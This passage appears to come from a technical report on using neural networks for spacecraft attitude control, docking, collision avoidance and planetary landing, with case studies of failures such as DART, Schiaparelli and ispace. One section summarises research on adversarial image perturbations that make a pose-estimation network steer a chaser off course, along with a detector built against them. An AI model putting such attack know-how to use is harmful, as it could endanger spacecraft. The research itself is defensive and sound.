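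No experiment triggered the Safety Cage. This is a good sign for the network, but it means the flights did not test the shutdown in a real emergency. Switching everything off is a suitable response only because InnoCube can generate power while tumbling. On a satellite like Hitomi, the monitor would have to switch to another controller that could find the Sun, and engineers would have to verify that controller's settings too.

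### What the flight revealed

Several things about the satellite differed from what the team had planned or simulated.

| Finding | Why it mattered | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| InnoCube was unexpectedly magnetic, so Earth's field kept turning it | Its strongest magnetism was 0.46 ampere-square-metres, but one coil could cancel only about 0.35 | Used one set of coils and accepted the rest, because using the second set meant running both control computers at once |
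| One gyroscope axis had a bias of 0.76 degrees per second | Uncorrected, this would make the estimate wrong by 91 degrees in two minutes | Recalibrated it from flight data |
| Each wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond after being switched on | The satellite could start a turn with only some of its wheels working | Left the simulation unchanged |
| Wheels sometimes did not respond near zero speed, and speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute | One manoeuvre on 8 December took 132 seconds to settle | Left the simulation unchanged |
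| Operators tightened the limits on rotation, wheel speed and torque after launch | The original network had trained without them | Flew the original network once, then retrained it |
| Early tests had to fit into passes of about 12 minutes | Tests of using the coils to slow the wheels needed more than half an hour | Tested only the part of the network that controlled the wheels |

The remaining magnetism fell within the range of errors used in the network's final training, but the simulation did not include the slow-starting wheels. Djebko and colleagues left them out to see whether the network would cope anyway. It did, partly because feedback corrects an error whatever its cause. The PD controller also kept working with the same wheels.

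### Accuracy relative to an arbitrary start

InnoCube has no star tracker, and its sun sensors and magnetometer together did not give an accurate continuous attitude. The experiments therefore used only gyroscopes. Before most manoeuvres, the team assigned a starting attitude to whatever direction the satellite was facing and commanded a turn from there. The results measure how closely the network brought the estimated attitude, rather than the satellite's true attitude, to the target.

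A gyroscope error would not appear in the results. A remaining bias of 0.01 degrees per second, smaller than the typical variation the team measured on the ground, would turn the satellite almost three degrees during the 276 seconds of steady pointing in October without changing the reported error. Hitomi would also have scored well by this measure during its drift, because its computer kept the estimated attitude on target while the real attitude moved away.

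Djebko and colleagues say they were testing only control, not the whole system, and the method is reasonable for that purpose. The runs were also short. No unsupervised experiment lasted more than 15 minutes, and the steady periods in the December comparisons lasted 24 to 100 seconds. A satellite that relied on the network would need it to work for months or years, through changes in temperature, worn bearings and the gradual build-up of speed in the wheels. The team plans longer experiments in which the network also controls the magnetic coils.

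### The earlier attempt on OPS-SAT

An Airbus team had tried to fly a learned controller three years earlier on OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite for software experiments. ESA's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022) describes a design pairing a conventional controller with a small neural network. Unlike InnoCube's network, this one would have continued learning in orbit by trying random changes to its commands and keeping those that improved the pointing. Learning could take more than a day of flight time. The conventional controller would have kept the satellite under control at the start, and ESA notes that operators could switch the network off if it behaved unsafely.

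The network never controlled the satellite. The team first flew a simple program that tried to request attitude data from a separate control unit every half second. ESA reports that in a three-hour test, requests took about one second on average and up to 13 seconds, and about one in eight failed. For the last hour, the connection did not work. A controller that keeps receiving the same old reading will repeat the same command, which could have caused a large unwanted turn on OPS-SAT. The team changed the software to command zero torque whenever no new reading arrived.

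In November 2022 the team sent a fixed sequence of wheel commands without feedback. One turn appeared to go in the wrong direction, data were missing for another, and the third was barely noticeable. The team planned another test to check for a sign error, the kind of mistake that had destroyed Hitomi. Corrupted files on the satellite prevented further tests in early December, and the project dropped the in-flight learning campaign. SatNews' *Mission completed for ESA’s OPS-SAT laboratory* (2024) reported in June 2024 that the mission had ended. The network may have worked well, but the team spent most of the project on the connections around it.

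### Slow drift and fast spin-up

At worst, bad attitude control causes the loss of the spacecraft, whether it drifts slowly or spins up fast. A slow drift leaves more time to prevent the loss.

A drift like Hitomi's takes almost three hours to turn a panel 60 degrees from the Sun, and the battery extends the time before power runs out. Controllers can reset the estimate or command safe mode if they have a contact and recognise the problem. Hitomi's controllers had three contacts in which they could have responded, although they would have had to diagnose the problem quickly. The most useful backup against drift is an independent measurement. A sun sensor that did not depend on Hitomi's attitude estimate could have revealed the error.

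A spacecraft can spin up too fast for ground operators to help. Hitomi broke apart about half an hour after its thrusters took over and six hours before its next contact. InnoCube's wheels could spin it past its rotation limit in seconds, even with an operator watching. The backup therefore has to be on board. It can be a simple program that measures the rotation rate and cuts power to the wheels or thrusters when the rate is too high. If the spacecraft cannot survive a tumble, it also needs a separate way to stop rotating and find the Sun.

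A learned controller for slow, fine pointing is a reasonable early use of AI if hard limits prevent a fast spin and an independent sensor checks the attitude estimate. InnoCube had such limits, but its experiments did not check the attitude with an independent sensor. Thrusters require more caution than small reaction wheels because they can keep adding spin until their fuel runs out, while a wheel can add no more once it reaches its maximum speed.

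## Rendezvous, docking and collision avoidance

Spacecraft also use thrusters to change position, which becomes dangerous when another object is nearby. Moving the wrong way uses fuel that the spacecraft cannot replace, and correcting the mistake uses more. The spacecraft may also hit something before it can make the correction. By contrast, a satellite that turns the wrong way can often turn back using electricity that its solar panels replace.

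Even a gentle bump can snap an antenna or jam a docking port on either craft. Satellites on crossing orbits can meet at more than 10 kilometres per second, and at that speed each kilogram carries as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. When Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided in 2009, they broke into about 2,000 pieces large enough to track. Many stayed in orbit for years and threatened other operators' satellites.

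Movement in orbit is also hard to judge by eye. Firing a thruster to speed up raises the orbit, and a higher orbit takes longer, so the spacecraft falls behind where it would have been. After one orbit, the shift is about

Δx = 3 × Δv × T

where Δv is the change in speed and T is the duration of the orbit. In a 95-minute orbit, an unwanted change of one centimetre per second shifts the spacecraft by about 170 metres.

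### From the first hold point to capture

In a rendezvous, one spacecraft (the chaser) approaches another (the target). The chaser starts tens of kilometres away and uses satellite navigation or ground tracking to close the distance. It then stops at a series of hold points, where controllers, crew or software check its condition before it continues. SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule, for example, can hold at about 400, 220 and 20 metres from the International Space Station.

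Closer in, the chaser needs relative navigation, which can use cameras, lasers or radar to measure its position and speed with respect to the target. Position is enough far from the target, but to dock, the chaser must also determine which way the target is facing.

A keep-out zone surrounds the target, and the chaser may enter only with permission. Around the space station, this zone is a sphere with a 200-metre radius. For satellite servicing, Thales Alenia Space (2024) describes a keep-out zone and a larger approach zone, each with its own "go" or "no-go" decision. The ground or the onboard software can stop the approach for safety or because the mission is unlikely to succeed.

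An abort takes the chaser away from the target. Designers prefer approach paths on which a chaser whose engines had failed would drift past the target, but the last few metres have to lead straight to it. There the chaser keeps to a speed limit that falls as it gets closer, so that its thrusters can still stop it. At 10 centimetres per second, the last 20 metres take 200 seconds.

Capture happens when latches or a robotic arm connect the two craft. The target usually stops controlling its attitude just before contact, because the two control systems could otherwise work against each other. If the latches fail to close, the chaser may push the target away or set it tumbling.

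### How DART hit its target

In April 2005 NASA launched the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART), a spacecraft unrelated to the later DART probe that struck an asteroid. It was meant to approach a small satellite called MUBLCOM without help. Its designers gave it no way to receive commands, which they considered consistent with a test of autonomy.

NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes a failure of conventional software. DART estimated its own position and speed and compared the estimate with GPS measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's readings. But that receiver's speed readings were off by about 0.6 metres per second, which, if uncorrected, puts the estimated position off by more than 100 metres in three minutes. The estimate kept drifting away from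 the measurements, and the software reset itself about every three minutes. The thrusters wasted fuel correcting errors that did not exist.

The team had several chances to prevent this:

- They knew about the bug in the receiver but never installed the fix.
- Their simulator assumed that the receiver measured speed perfectly. Most of the team thought the navigation software did not use that reading.
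- The software was supposed to tolerate speed errors of up to 2 metres per second, but the design could not.
- Shortly before launch, they lowered the gain, so measurements counted for less. Schedule pressure kept them from testing the change properly. Investigators found that the original gain would have ended the cycle of resets.

Hitomi's trouble began with a gain that was too high, so neither setting is safe in general.

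The navigation error then led to a collision. At close range, DART's laser sensor could measure the target's direction, distance and orientation. To switch on the sensor's full capability, DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. The sensor continued to supply accurate directions but no distance, so DART headed straight for MUBLCOM without a reliable measure of how close it was.

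DART's collision-avoidance function activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same faulty navigation data. At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation system showed it 130 metres away and retreating.

Both spacecraft survived the collision. MUBLCOM moved to a slightly higher orbit and worked again after an automatic reset. Less than four minutes after the collision, DART began its retirement manoeuvres because it had calculated that its fuel was nearly gone, although about 30% remained. The $110 million mission met none of its 14 requirements for close operations. Ground staff had noticed the navigation problem and the heavy fuel use hours earlier, but they could not intervene.

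NASA's investigators recommended that collision avoidance use sensors completely independent of the main navigation sensors. They also wanted engineers to verify simulators as rigorously as flight software, which matters even more for neural networks that learn in a simulator. Conventional methods could still achieve automated rendezvous, however. Orbital Express carried out autonomous rendezvous, capture and refuelling in 2007, according to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025), an account of a US Air Force research programme called STARS.

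### How a network estimates position and orientation

MUBLCOM carried reflectors for DART's laser sensor, but dead satellites and debris usually have no such aids. *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025) explains that a chaser approaching an unprepared target has to rely on its own sensors. A single camera is attractive because it is light and cheap and needs little power. A neural network can use the camera's images to estimate the target's pose (its position and orientation relative to the camera).

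One common method has three steps:

1. Engineers choose points on the target, such as corners and antenna tips, whose positions they know from a computer model of the spacecraft.
2. The network estimates where each point appears in the image and gives a confidence for each.
3. A conventional program finds the pose that would put the points in those places.

Other networks skip the points and output the pose directly.

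Small errors in measuring an image can cause large errors in the estimated distance. If a camera's focal length is f pixels, a target W metres wide at distance Z appears fW/Z pixels wide. With f = 1,000, a one-metre target is 100 pixels wide at 10 metres and 20 pixels wide at 50 metres. A one-pixel error in that width changes the estimated distance by about 10 centimetres at the shorter range and 2.5 metres at the longer one.

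Training requires thousands of images with known poses, which are hard to collect in orbit, so engineers render them from the computer model. These renderings seldom reproduce the crinkled foil, glare and black shadows of a real satellite in sunlight, so the network may learn to rely on details that look different in real images. Researchers have tried to make networks less sensitive to these differences. One example is SPNv3, presented in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024).

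### When the error margin is wrong

A chaser could respond to a bad estimate if it could calculate how large the error might be. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) tests a method for calculating this margin. The test uses SPEED+, a public collection of 59,960 rendered images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 photographs of a laboratory mock-up. Some photographs imitate soft light reflected from Earth, and others imitate direct sunlight.

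The network estimates the position of 11 points in each image. For each calibration image, whose true pose is known, the researchers calculate a score:

s = max (pₖ × dₖ)

Here dₖ is the error for point k in pixels, and pₖ is the network's confidence in that point. For errors of the same size, the score is therefore higher when the network is more confident. To get a 90% margin, they choose a threshold τ so that about 90% of the scores are at or below it. In a new image, they draw a circle of radius τ/pₖ around each estimated point. The possible poses are those that put every point inside its circle.

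The true pose should then be among them at least 90% of the time, but only if the new images are statistically similar to the calibration images. The researchers first calibrated the method on rendered images and tested it on photographs. They then used another network to make the rendered images look like the photographs, kept the original pose labels, and calibrated again. The table uses their results with CycleGAN, one of two image-translation networks they tried. A silent failure is a set of possible poses that looks valid but excludes the true one.

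| Intended coverage | Lighting | Coverage, rendered calibration | Silent failures | Coverage, translated calibration | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Soft | 80.4% | 8.0% | 93.6% | 2.9% |
| 90% | Direct | 66.0% | 18.1% | 92.9% | 2.9% |
| 80% | Soft | 31.2% | 41.3% | 92.8% | 2.2% |
| 80% | Direct | 10.6% | 40.9% | 91.3% | 2.6% |
| 70% | Soft | 10.4% | 43.5% | 92.1% | 1.3% |
| 70% | Direct | 1.5% | 26.0% | 87.9% | 3.1% |

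These figures measure how reliable the margin is, but not how much the pose estimates worsened. For a chaser, though, an undetected error may matter more than a larger average error. The other failures in the table were easier to handle because no pose fitted all the circles, which signals an error.

Translation made the margins more reliable mostly by making them wider. In the examples shown by Chenni and colleagues, the typical radius of the 90% circle grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. Such a margin may be reliable but too wide for docking. The test was also favourable, because the translation network had trained on the test photographs, though without their pose labels. A mission to a dead satellite may have no recent close-up photographs until the chaser arrives.

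### The SAFEXPLAIN docking demonstration

Engineers can also put checks around the network. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, tried this for cars, trains and spacecraft. The company AIKO led the space study, in which a chaser used a network to estimate a satellite's pose during docking. The images were greyscale and generally low-resolution, according to AIoDP's *Towards safely automating space mission operations* (2023), and the team simulated the inputs and outputs instead of buying flight equipment.

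The project's report to the EU, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, distinguishes three degrees of reliance on AI. The AI can supply extra information, take part in managing safety, or carry out the safety function itself. The docking study seems closest to the second of these, since insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) says that the AI influenced decisions but did not determine them alone.

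The project also developed checks for three reasons to doubt a network's output. The input may differ from the training data, the network may be unreliable even on familiar input, or the image may contain too little information, as might happen when the target is half hidden in shadow.

AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes a live demonstration of a simulated approach. The team added sensor noise, delayed some images and disturbed the neural network. The diagnostics detected every fault, while a separate safety module kept assessing whether docking was still feasible. The demonstration is weak evidence for AIKO's conclusion that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality", because the team chose the faults, AIKO gives no pose errors or false-alarm rates, and the network ran on an NVIDIA Orin, a computer common in ground robotics. The design is the more useful result, because it lets a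 supervisor block docking when the network's output looks doubtful.

### Manipulated images

An attacker might also alter the images. Wang, Aouf and colleagues studied this with ESA funding in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023). ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2025) describes research on such attacks against spacecraft guidance as very new.

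The attack changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the network's error:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image, L is the network's error, ∇ₓL measures how changing each pixel affects that error, and ε sets how much each pixel changes. At ε = 0.05, each pixel changes by 5% of the brightness range, which a person may not notice.

In a simulated approach from 60 metres to 10, altering ten images in a row at this strength made the chaser miss its destination if the attack began 20 metres away or closer. Altering 20 images had the same effect when the attack began at 50 metres. At ε = 0.01, none of the reported attacks succeeded.

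To detect attacks, the researchers calculated how much each of 1,000 internal features contributed to each of the pose network's nine outputs. They then trained a second network to recognise the patterns that altered images produce in these contributions. This network classified 99.2% of images correctly in simulation and 96.3% in tests with photographs of a one-ninth-scale satellite model. The results for individual attack strengths average slightly higher, at 99.5% and 97.8%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

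The detector's accuracy on the photographs fell to 90.4% for the faintest changes. This drop matters because faint changes, which were harmless in the simulated approach, disturbed the position estimate more on the photographs. The detector was also trained on the same kind of attack used in the test, so it might miss other kinds.

The attack needs access to the digital image, and Wang and colleagues leave open how anyone would carry it out physically. An intruder who could already edit camera data on board might find easier ways to cause a collision. The researchers also have no method yet for recovering the correct pose after an alarm, so the chaser would have to use another sensor or abort.

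### Avoiding a collision with days of warning

Most satellites never dock, but they all share space with debris and other satellites. The US military and private companies track these objects, predict close passes and warn operators, often several days ahead. Operators get no warning about objects too small to track, and no software on the satellite can make up for that.

Operators decide whether to move by estimating the probability of a collision. If the uncertainty in the relative position is the same in both directions across the path, the probability is roughly

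P = (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance and σ is the uncertainty. Suppose that R is 5 metres and d is 200 metres. With an uncertainty of 100 metres, the probability is about 1 in 6,000. Better tracking that halves the uncertainty and confirms the distance reduces it to about 1 in 600,000. But very poor tracking also gives a low figure. With an uncertainty of one kilometre, the result is about 1 in 80,000, because the object could be almost anywhere. A low probability can therefore mean that a collision is unlikely or that the data are bad.

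Many operators move a satellite if the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. They also have to choose when to move it. Acting early saves fuel because a small change in speed has more time to shift the satellite's position. A change of one centimetre per second moves a satellite only 170 metres along its path in one orbit, but about 2.6 kilometres in a day. However, waiting brings better tracking data, which often show that no manoeuvre is needed.

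SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite constellation, uses a much lower threshold of about 3 in 10 million. The company reported to the US Federal Communications Commission that it made 49,384 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2024 and 144,404 in the six months to May 2025. It made about 149,000 in the following six months. A larger fleet and a lower threshold both produce more manoeuvres, so the rise doesn't mean that the danger tripled. If the average collision probability before each manoeuvre were one in a million, 144,404 manoeuvres would have prevented about 0.14 collisions.

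The low threshold still makes sense for a large fleet. An operator who ignored 10,000 close passes, each with a collision probability just below 1 in 10,000, should expect about one collision. At Starlink's threshold, the operator would have to ignore more than three million passes to expect one.

Starlink satellites plan and carry out collision-avoidance manoeuvres automatically, using tracking data sent from the ground. SpaceX describes a method that predicts orbits, calculates the probability of a collision and compares it with a threshold. This method needs no learned component, and the company has not said that it uses one for this task.

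Researchers have tried using machine learning to advise operators. *Robust AI for STM* (Sánchez Fernández-Mellado) presents CASSANDRA, a system that uses AI to support space traffic decisions when the data are uncertain. But in a 2019 ESA competition to predict the final risk of a close pass from earlier warnings, most teams could not beat a rule that assumed the latest risk estimate would stay the same.

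### When both satellites move

A manoeuvre that is safe on its own can be dangerous if the other satellite moves too. Suppose two satellites are on course to collide, and each operator raises its satellite by 500 metres at the predicted collision point. The satellites will still collide, even if both manoeuvres go as planned. If only one satellite moves, the other operator's prediction is wrong until new tracking data or a message arrives.

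In September 2019 ESA moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite. The two organisations had been in contact earlier, when the risk was still low. The risk then rose above the usual threshold, but SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing the later messages. ESA carried out the manoeuvre half an orbit before the close pass. The problem was in communication between the operators rather than in the calculations.

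Operators can prevent a double manoeuvre by agreeing in advance who moves. Under a 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites move out of the way and NASA's spacecraft generally hold their course. SpaceX also shares its satellites' predicted paths. These arrangements work only between operators who take part. SpaceX said that a newly launched Chinese satellite passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite in December 2025, and that the launch operator had not shared trajectory data.

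A learned planner could make coordination harder if other operators could not predict its choices. A simple published rule, such as "the satellite with electric thrusters moves", may waste some fuel, but it lets both operators work out beforehand which satellite will move.

### Answers to the four questions

| Function | Worst failure | Time to harm | Can people step in? | Independent backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
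| Relative navigation from images | Collision that destroys both craft or kills a crew | Seconds to minutes at close range | At hold points; later only with a live link or an alert crew | Laser or radar that does not use the camera |
| Abort during an approach | The same | Seconds to minutes | Often too late | A path that drifts clear, or a second abort system with its own sensors |
| Capture | Damaged ports, or both craft tumbling | Seconds | Sometimes, if a crew is watching | Backing away to try again, if fuel and equipment allow |
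| Avoiding satellites and tracked debris | Loss of both satellites and lasting debris | Hours to days after the first warning | Usually | A manoeuvre by the other satellite, if it can move and its operator agrees |

Conventional calculations already handle collision avoidance between satellites, and people have time to check the decisions. The case for neural networks is stronger in image-based navigation, because the chaser may have only an unprepared target's appearance to navigate by, but an error near the target leaves little time to respond. A sensible first use would be to have a network guide the chaser between hold points far from the target while a laser separately measures the distance. The abort system would use the laser measurements and not the network's output. On DART, the equivalent system had 83 seconds to act and no independent distance measurement.

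## Landing and driving on other worlds

A spacecraft that aborts a docking can drift clear and try again, but a lander that stops braking falls to the ground. Driving uses many of the same cameras and calculations as landing but needs much less trust because a rover can stop.

### From entry to touchdown

NASA's Perseverance rover landed in Jezero crater on Mars on 18 February 2021. It entered the atmosphere at almost 20,000 kilometres per hour, and drag on its heat shield removed most of that speed. The capsule flew at a slight tilt to produce some lift, and steered by rolling to change the lift's direction. It then ejected weights to straighten itself and opened its parachute at an altitude of 11.94 kilometres, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021). The software timed the parachute's opening by the distance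 to the landing target.

About 20 seconds later, the capsule dropped its heat shield, uncovering a camera and a radar that measured altitude by bouncing signals off the ground. *'7 minutes of terror'* (2021) explains that a parachute could slow the vehicle only to about 300 kilometres per hour in the thin Martian air, so engines had to slow it further. At 2,100 metres, the rover and the rocket-powered frame attached to it, called the descent stage, separated from the parachute. According to NASA, the descent stage flew to a landing spot that the onboard software had selected and slowed to 2.7 kilometres per hour. About 20 metres above the ground, it lowered the rover on cables, and the wheels touched down 12 seconds later.

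The Moon has almost no atmosphere, so a lunar lander has to slow down with a long engine burn. The Japanese company ispace planned for its first lander to take about an hour to descend from 100 kilometres.

A Mars landing is over before controllers hear that it has begun, so they could not have responded to a fault, and the lander had no safe mode in which to wait for their help. If the descent stage's engines had failed to start at 2,100 metres, the rover would have hit the ground about 18 seconds later. JPL's *Landing* states that a failure of any system during entry, descent and landing can end the mission.

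A lunar lander has slightly more choice because it can stay in orbit and postpone its descent. Once it has begun braking, however, it can return to orbit only if it has enough spare fuel or a separate ascent stage like the Apollo landers had, and robotic landers usually have neither.

### Terrain-relative navigation on Perseverance

Jezero crater contains cliffs, rocks and dunes that could trap a rover. Engineers mapped these hazards from orbital images before launch, so the lander could avoid them if it could determine its position on the map. Mars has no satellite navigation system, so the lander compared pictures of the ground with the map, a method called terrain-relative navigation.

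JPL describes the matching process, which had two levels of detail:

1. The software used its estimates of altitude and attitude to stretch and rotate each camera image until it had the same scale and viewpoint as the map.
2. For a rough position, it took patches 128 pixels wide and searched for each one in a map area 1,024 pixels wide. Each map pixel covered 12 metres, so the search area was about 12 kilometres across. The software matched 15 landmarks in three images.
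3. For a precise position, it searched for patches 15 pixels wide in areas about 600 metres across, using a map with six-metre pixels. It matched up to 150 landmarks in each image and combined the results with measurements of the lander's motion.

To find a match, the software moves a patch across the map and calculates at each position how well the two patterns of light and dark agree. A common measure of agreement is

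c = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of each pixel in the patch and in the map, and ā and b̄ are the averages. A perfect match scores 1. Subtracting the averages means that a darker image can still match, but shadows that have moved since the map was made can lower the score.

Once the lander knew its position, a second program, Safe Target Selection, looked for the safest spot that the lander had enough fuel to reach. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) reports that Perseverance landed five metres from the selected point. The requirement was 60 metres or less, and engineers had predicted an error of 33 metres before the landing (Chen, Casoliva and colleagues, 2021, *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*). One landing cannot show how often the system would be this accurate,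 but engineers had also tested it from a helicopter, on flight hardware and in thousands of simulated landings.

None of these steps needs a learned component. JPL calls the matching "traditional template matching", and an engineer can recalculate any score from the image and the map. The choice of target relies on hazards people identified or inferred months earlier.

The system was added to the one that had landed the Curiosity rover in 2012. In *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System*, Johnson (2021) stresses that it "does no harm" to the older system, which could still land without it. If the camera had found no matches, the lander would have come down without steering around the mapped hazards, and might still have survived. A wrong position reported with high confidence would have been more dangerous, because it could have sent the lander towards a hazard.

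### How Schiaparelli calculated a negative altitude

Schiaparelli, an ESA lander meant to demonstrate a Mars landing before a later rover mission, crashed on 19 October 2016. The official inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traces the crash to a measurement error that lasted about a second.

The parachute opened normally at 14:45:23 UTC, and the capsule began to swing beneath it about two and a half times a second. One swing was faster than the lander's inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation and acceleration, could register. The unit set a flag to indicate that it had reached its limit, or saturated. While the flag was set, the software treated the capsule as rotating steadily at that limit.

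The software estimated attitude by adding up rotation over time, so the resulting error was roughly

attitude error = assumed rotation rate × duration of the flag

The team expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. If the lander were rotating at 200 degrees per second, for example, that would add an error of three degrees. But the flag lasted much longer, and the error reached about 165 degrees. The software calculated that the lander was almost upside down, although it was soon hanging steadily under its parachute.

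The error did no harm until the radar came on 56 seconds after the parachute opened. The radar correctly measured the distance r to the ground along the lander's axis. To turn this into altitude, the software used the angle θ between that axis and the vertical:

h = r × cos θ

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a measured distance of 3.7 kilometres gave an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres. The software detected that the radar reading did not match its other estimates, but after more than five seconds it used the radar anyway. Engineers had planned for a radar fault, but not for a wrong attitude estimate, and had reasoned that landing was impossible without the radar.

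Since the calculated altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, the software released it. It then started the thrusters, which were supposed to stop when the lander's energy fell below a set level. For each kilogram, this energy was approximately

E = gh + v²/2

where g is Martian gravity and v is speed. With h at −3.6 kilometres, the first term was about −13,000 joules. Even at 100 metres per second, the second would have added only 5,000. The software therefore shut the thrusters down after three seconds instead of the planned 30, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) explains. The lander fell 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres per hour, 69 seconds after the radar came on.

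The inquiry found that engineers should have expected the fast swinging. Their simulator left out how a parachute's open area changes as it inflates at supersonic speed, and this effect alone could explain the motion. NASA's more detailed model produced many cases that exceeded the sensor's limit. The test equipment also could not make the measurement unit sense motion, so engineers never tested the real unit with the navigation software in a simulated landing. After the unit was delivered, nobody tested how it behaved at saturation.

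Tolker-Nielsen's report recommends simple checks that could have exposed the error. For example, altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative number in one second. The radar echoes alone showed that the lander was not upside down. The inquiry board thought the lander might have recovered if its software had included a mode that used the radar to correct its attitude. It also judged that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. In that case, the other weaknesses might never have been found.

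### How ispace's lander rejected a correct altitude

ispace (2023) found that its first lander failed on 26 April 2023 because the software estimated the lander's altitude as zero while it was still about five kilometres above the Moon. The lander was upright and had slowed to less than one metre per second, as planned.

The error began when the lander crossed the rim of a crater. The ground dropped by about three kilometres, so the measured altitude rose sharply. The reading was correct, but it differed from the software's estimate by more than a set limit. A filter meant to protect the lander from a broken sensor rejected the reading as false and blocked the sensor's readings from then on.

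The lander kept descending slowly to make contact with the ground, although its software had already calculated that it was at ground level. At one metre per second, it would have needed more than 80 minutes to descend the remaining distance. It ran out of fuel first and fell. On the Moon, a fall from near that height takes more than a minute and ends at over 400 kilometres per hour.

The company had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. According to Jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129*, chief technology officer Ryo Ujiie said ispace chose the final site only a month before the December 2022 launch. It had tested extensively for the previous site, which was on a plain. ispace acknowledged that its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The filter worked as designed, but the cliff caused it to treat a correct reading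 as a fault.

### When the estimate is wrong and the sensor is right

In both landings, the software had correct measurements of the distance to the ground but relied on a wrong estimate of the lander's state. Schiaparelli's software combined a correct radar reading with a wrong attitude estimate, while ispace's kept a predicted altitude and discarded the sensor readings that conflicted with it. Hitomi's software made a similar mistake when it rejected correct star-tracker readings.

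A large difference between a measurement and a prediction shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Removing ispace's filter would not have solved the problem, because a single false reading could then have shut the engines down too early. A better filter could also check how readings change over time. A broken sensor may return scattered or frozen values, whereas ispace's lander was receiving readings from real ground. A second sensor could show which was wrong if it did not share the first one's weakness.

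Neither investigation found a learned component at fault. A neural network would not necessarily have done better than the conventional software, because engineers usually train landing networks in simulators. If the simulator did not include violent parachute motion or a three-kilometre cliff, the network would not have been trained on them either.

### Hazard detection on recent lunar landers

While landing, Perseverance could avoid only hazards that were on its map or that engineers had inferred from the map. The sharpest orbital images of Mars have pixels about 30 centimetres wide, so a half-metre rock is less than two pixels across. A lander can find smaller hazards by examining the ground as it descends, but it must then judge terrain that nobody on Earth has seen in such detail, with little time to correct a mistake.

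Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost landed on the Moon on 2 March 2025. During the last hour of its descent, it navigated by images of the terrain and checked for craters, slopes and rocks before choosing its final target, according to *Firefly Blue Ghost Mission 1 to the Moon*. Firefly had tested the system by flying it on a drone over a one-acre artificial moonscape. Jatan.space's *Moon Monday #215* cites Firefly's statement that the lander touched down inside its 100-metre target.

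Firefly Aerospace markets these vision systems as "AI-powered" but does not say in its product description whether they use a neural network. Conventional programs can also detect craters and rocks, so Blue Ghost is good evidence that automated hazard avoidance works, but it is uncertain whether it shows the same for learned hazard detection. No other lunar landing in 2025 is a clearer example of a learned detector succeeding.

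Two other commercial landers failed that year after problems measuring altitude, which a better rock detector would not have fixed. Intuitive Machines' Athena landed on its side in March, and the company cited noisy laser-altimeter readings, difficult lighting, and craters that looked different than in orbital images. ispace's second lander crashed in June after its laser rangefinder returned valid readings late.

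Researchers are still gathering evidence that learned navigation works. STELLA, an Australian system, detects craters in camera images and matches them with a lunar map. Xinhua's *Researchers develop crater-based AI system for lunar navigation* (2026) reports that STELLA usually found a spacecraft's position to within metres in a test with more than 15,000 images. But all the images were synthetic, and the system is for orbital mapping rather than landing.

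Real descent images would make a stronger test. ESA's *LandCam-X* (2026) describes a camera due to fly on the Griffin-1 lunar lander in late 2026. The camera will record the descent while the lander separately logs its position, speed and attitude. Engineers on Earth can then run a vision program on the images and compare its estimates with the log. The camera will not control Griffin-1, so a mistake in its software cannot cause a crash.

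### How a rover avoids hazards

Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours on 10 December 2025, an average of less than three centimetres a second. If its software finds no safe path, the rover can stop and wait for instructions. A stationary rover normally keeps its power, heating and radio contact.

Its onboard system, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints, the points along a route that controllers specify. A rover of this kind measures the terrain with two cameras set side by side. The same rock appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the difference d, in pixels, gives its distance:

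Z = fB / d

where f is the cameras' focal length in pixels and B is the distance between them. Suppose that f is 1,000 and B is 40 centimetres. A rock four metres away shifts by 100 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about four centimetres. At 20 metres, the rock shifts by only 20 pixels, and the same error changes the estimate by about a metre.

The software turns these distances into a height map and compares possible paths across it. It rejects paths that would tilt the rover too far or bring a rock too close to its underside. The rover then drives a short way, and the software repeats the process with new images. Because distant measurements are less accurate and rocks hide the ground behind them, AutoNav is poor at planning far ahead.

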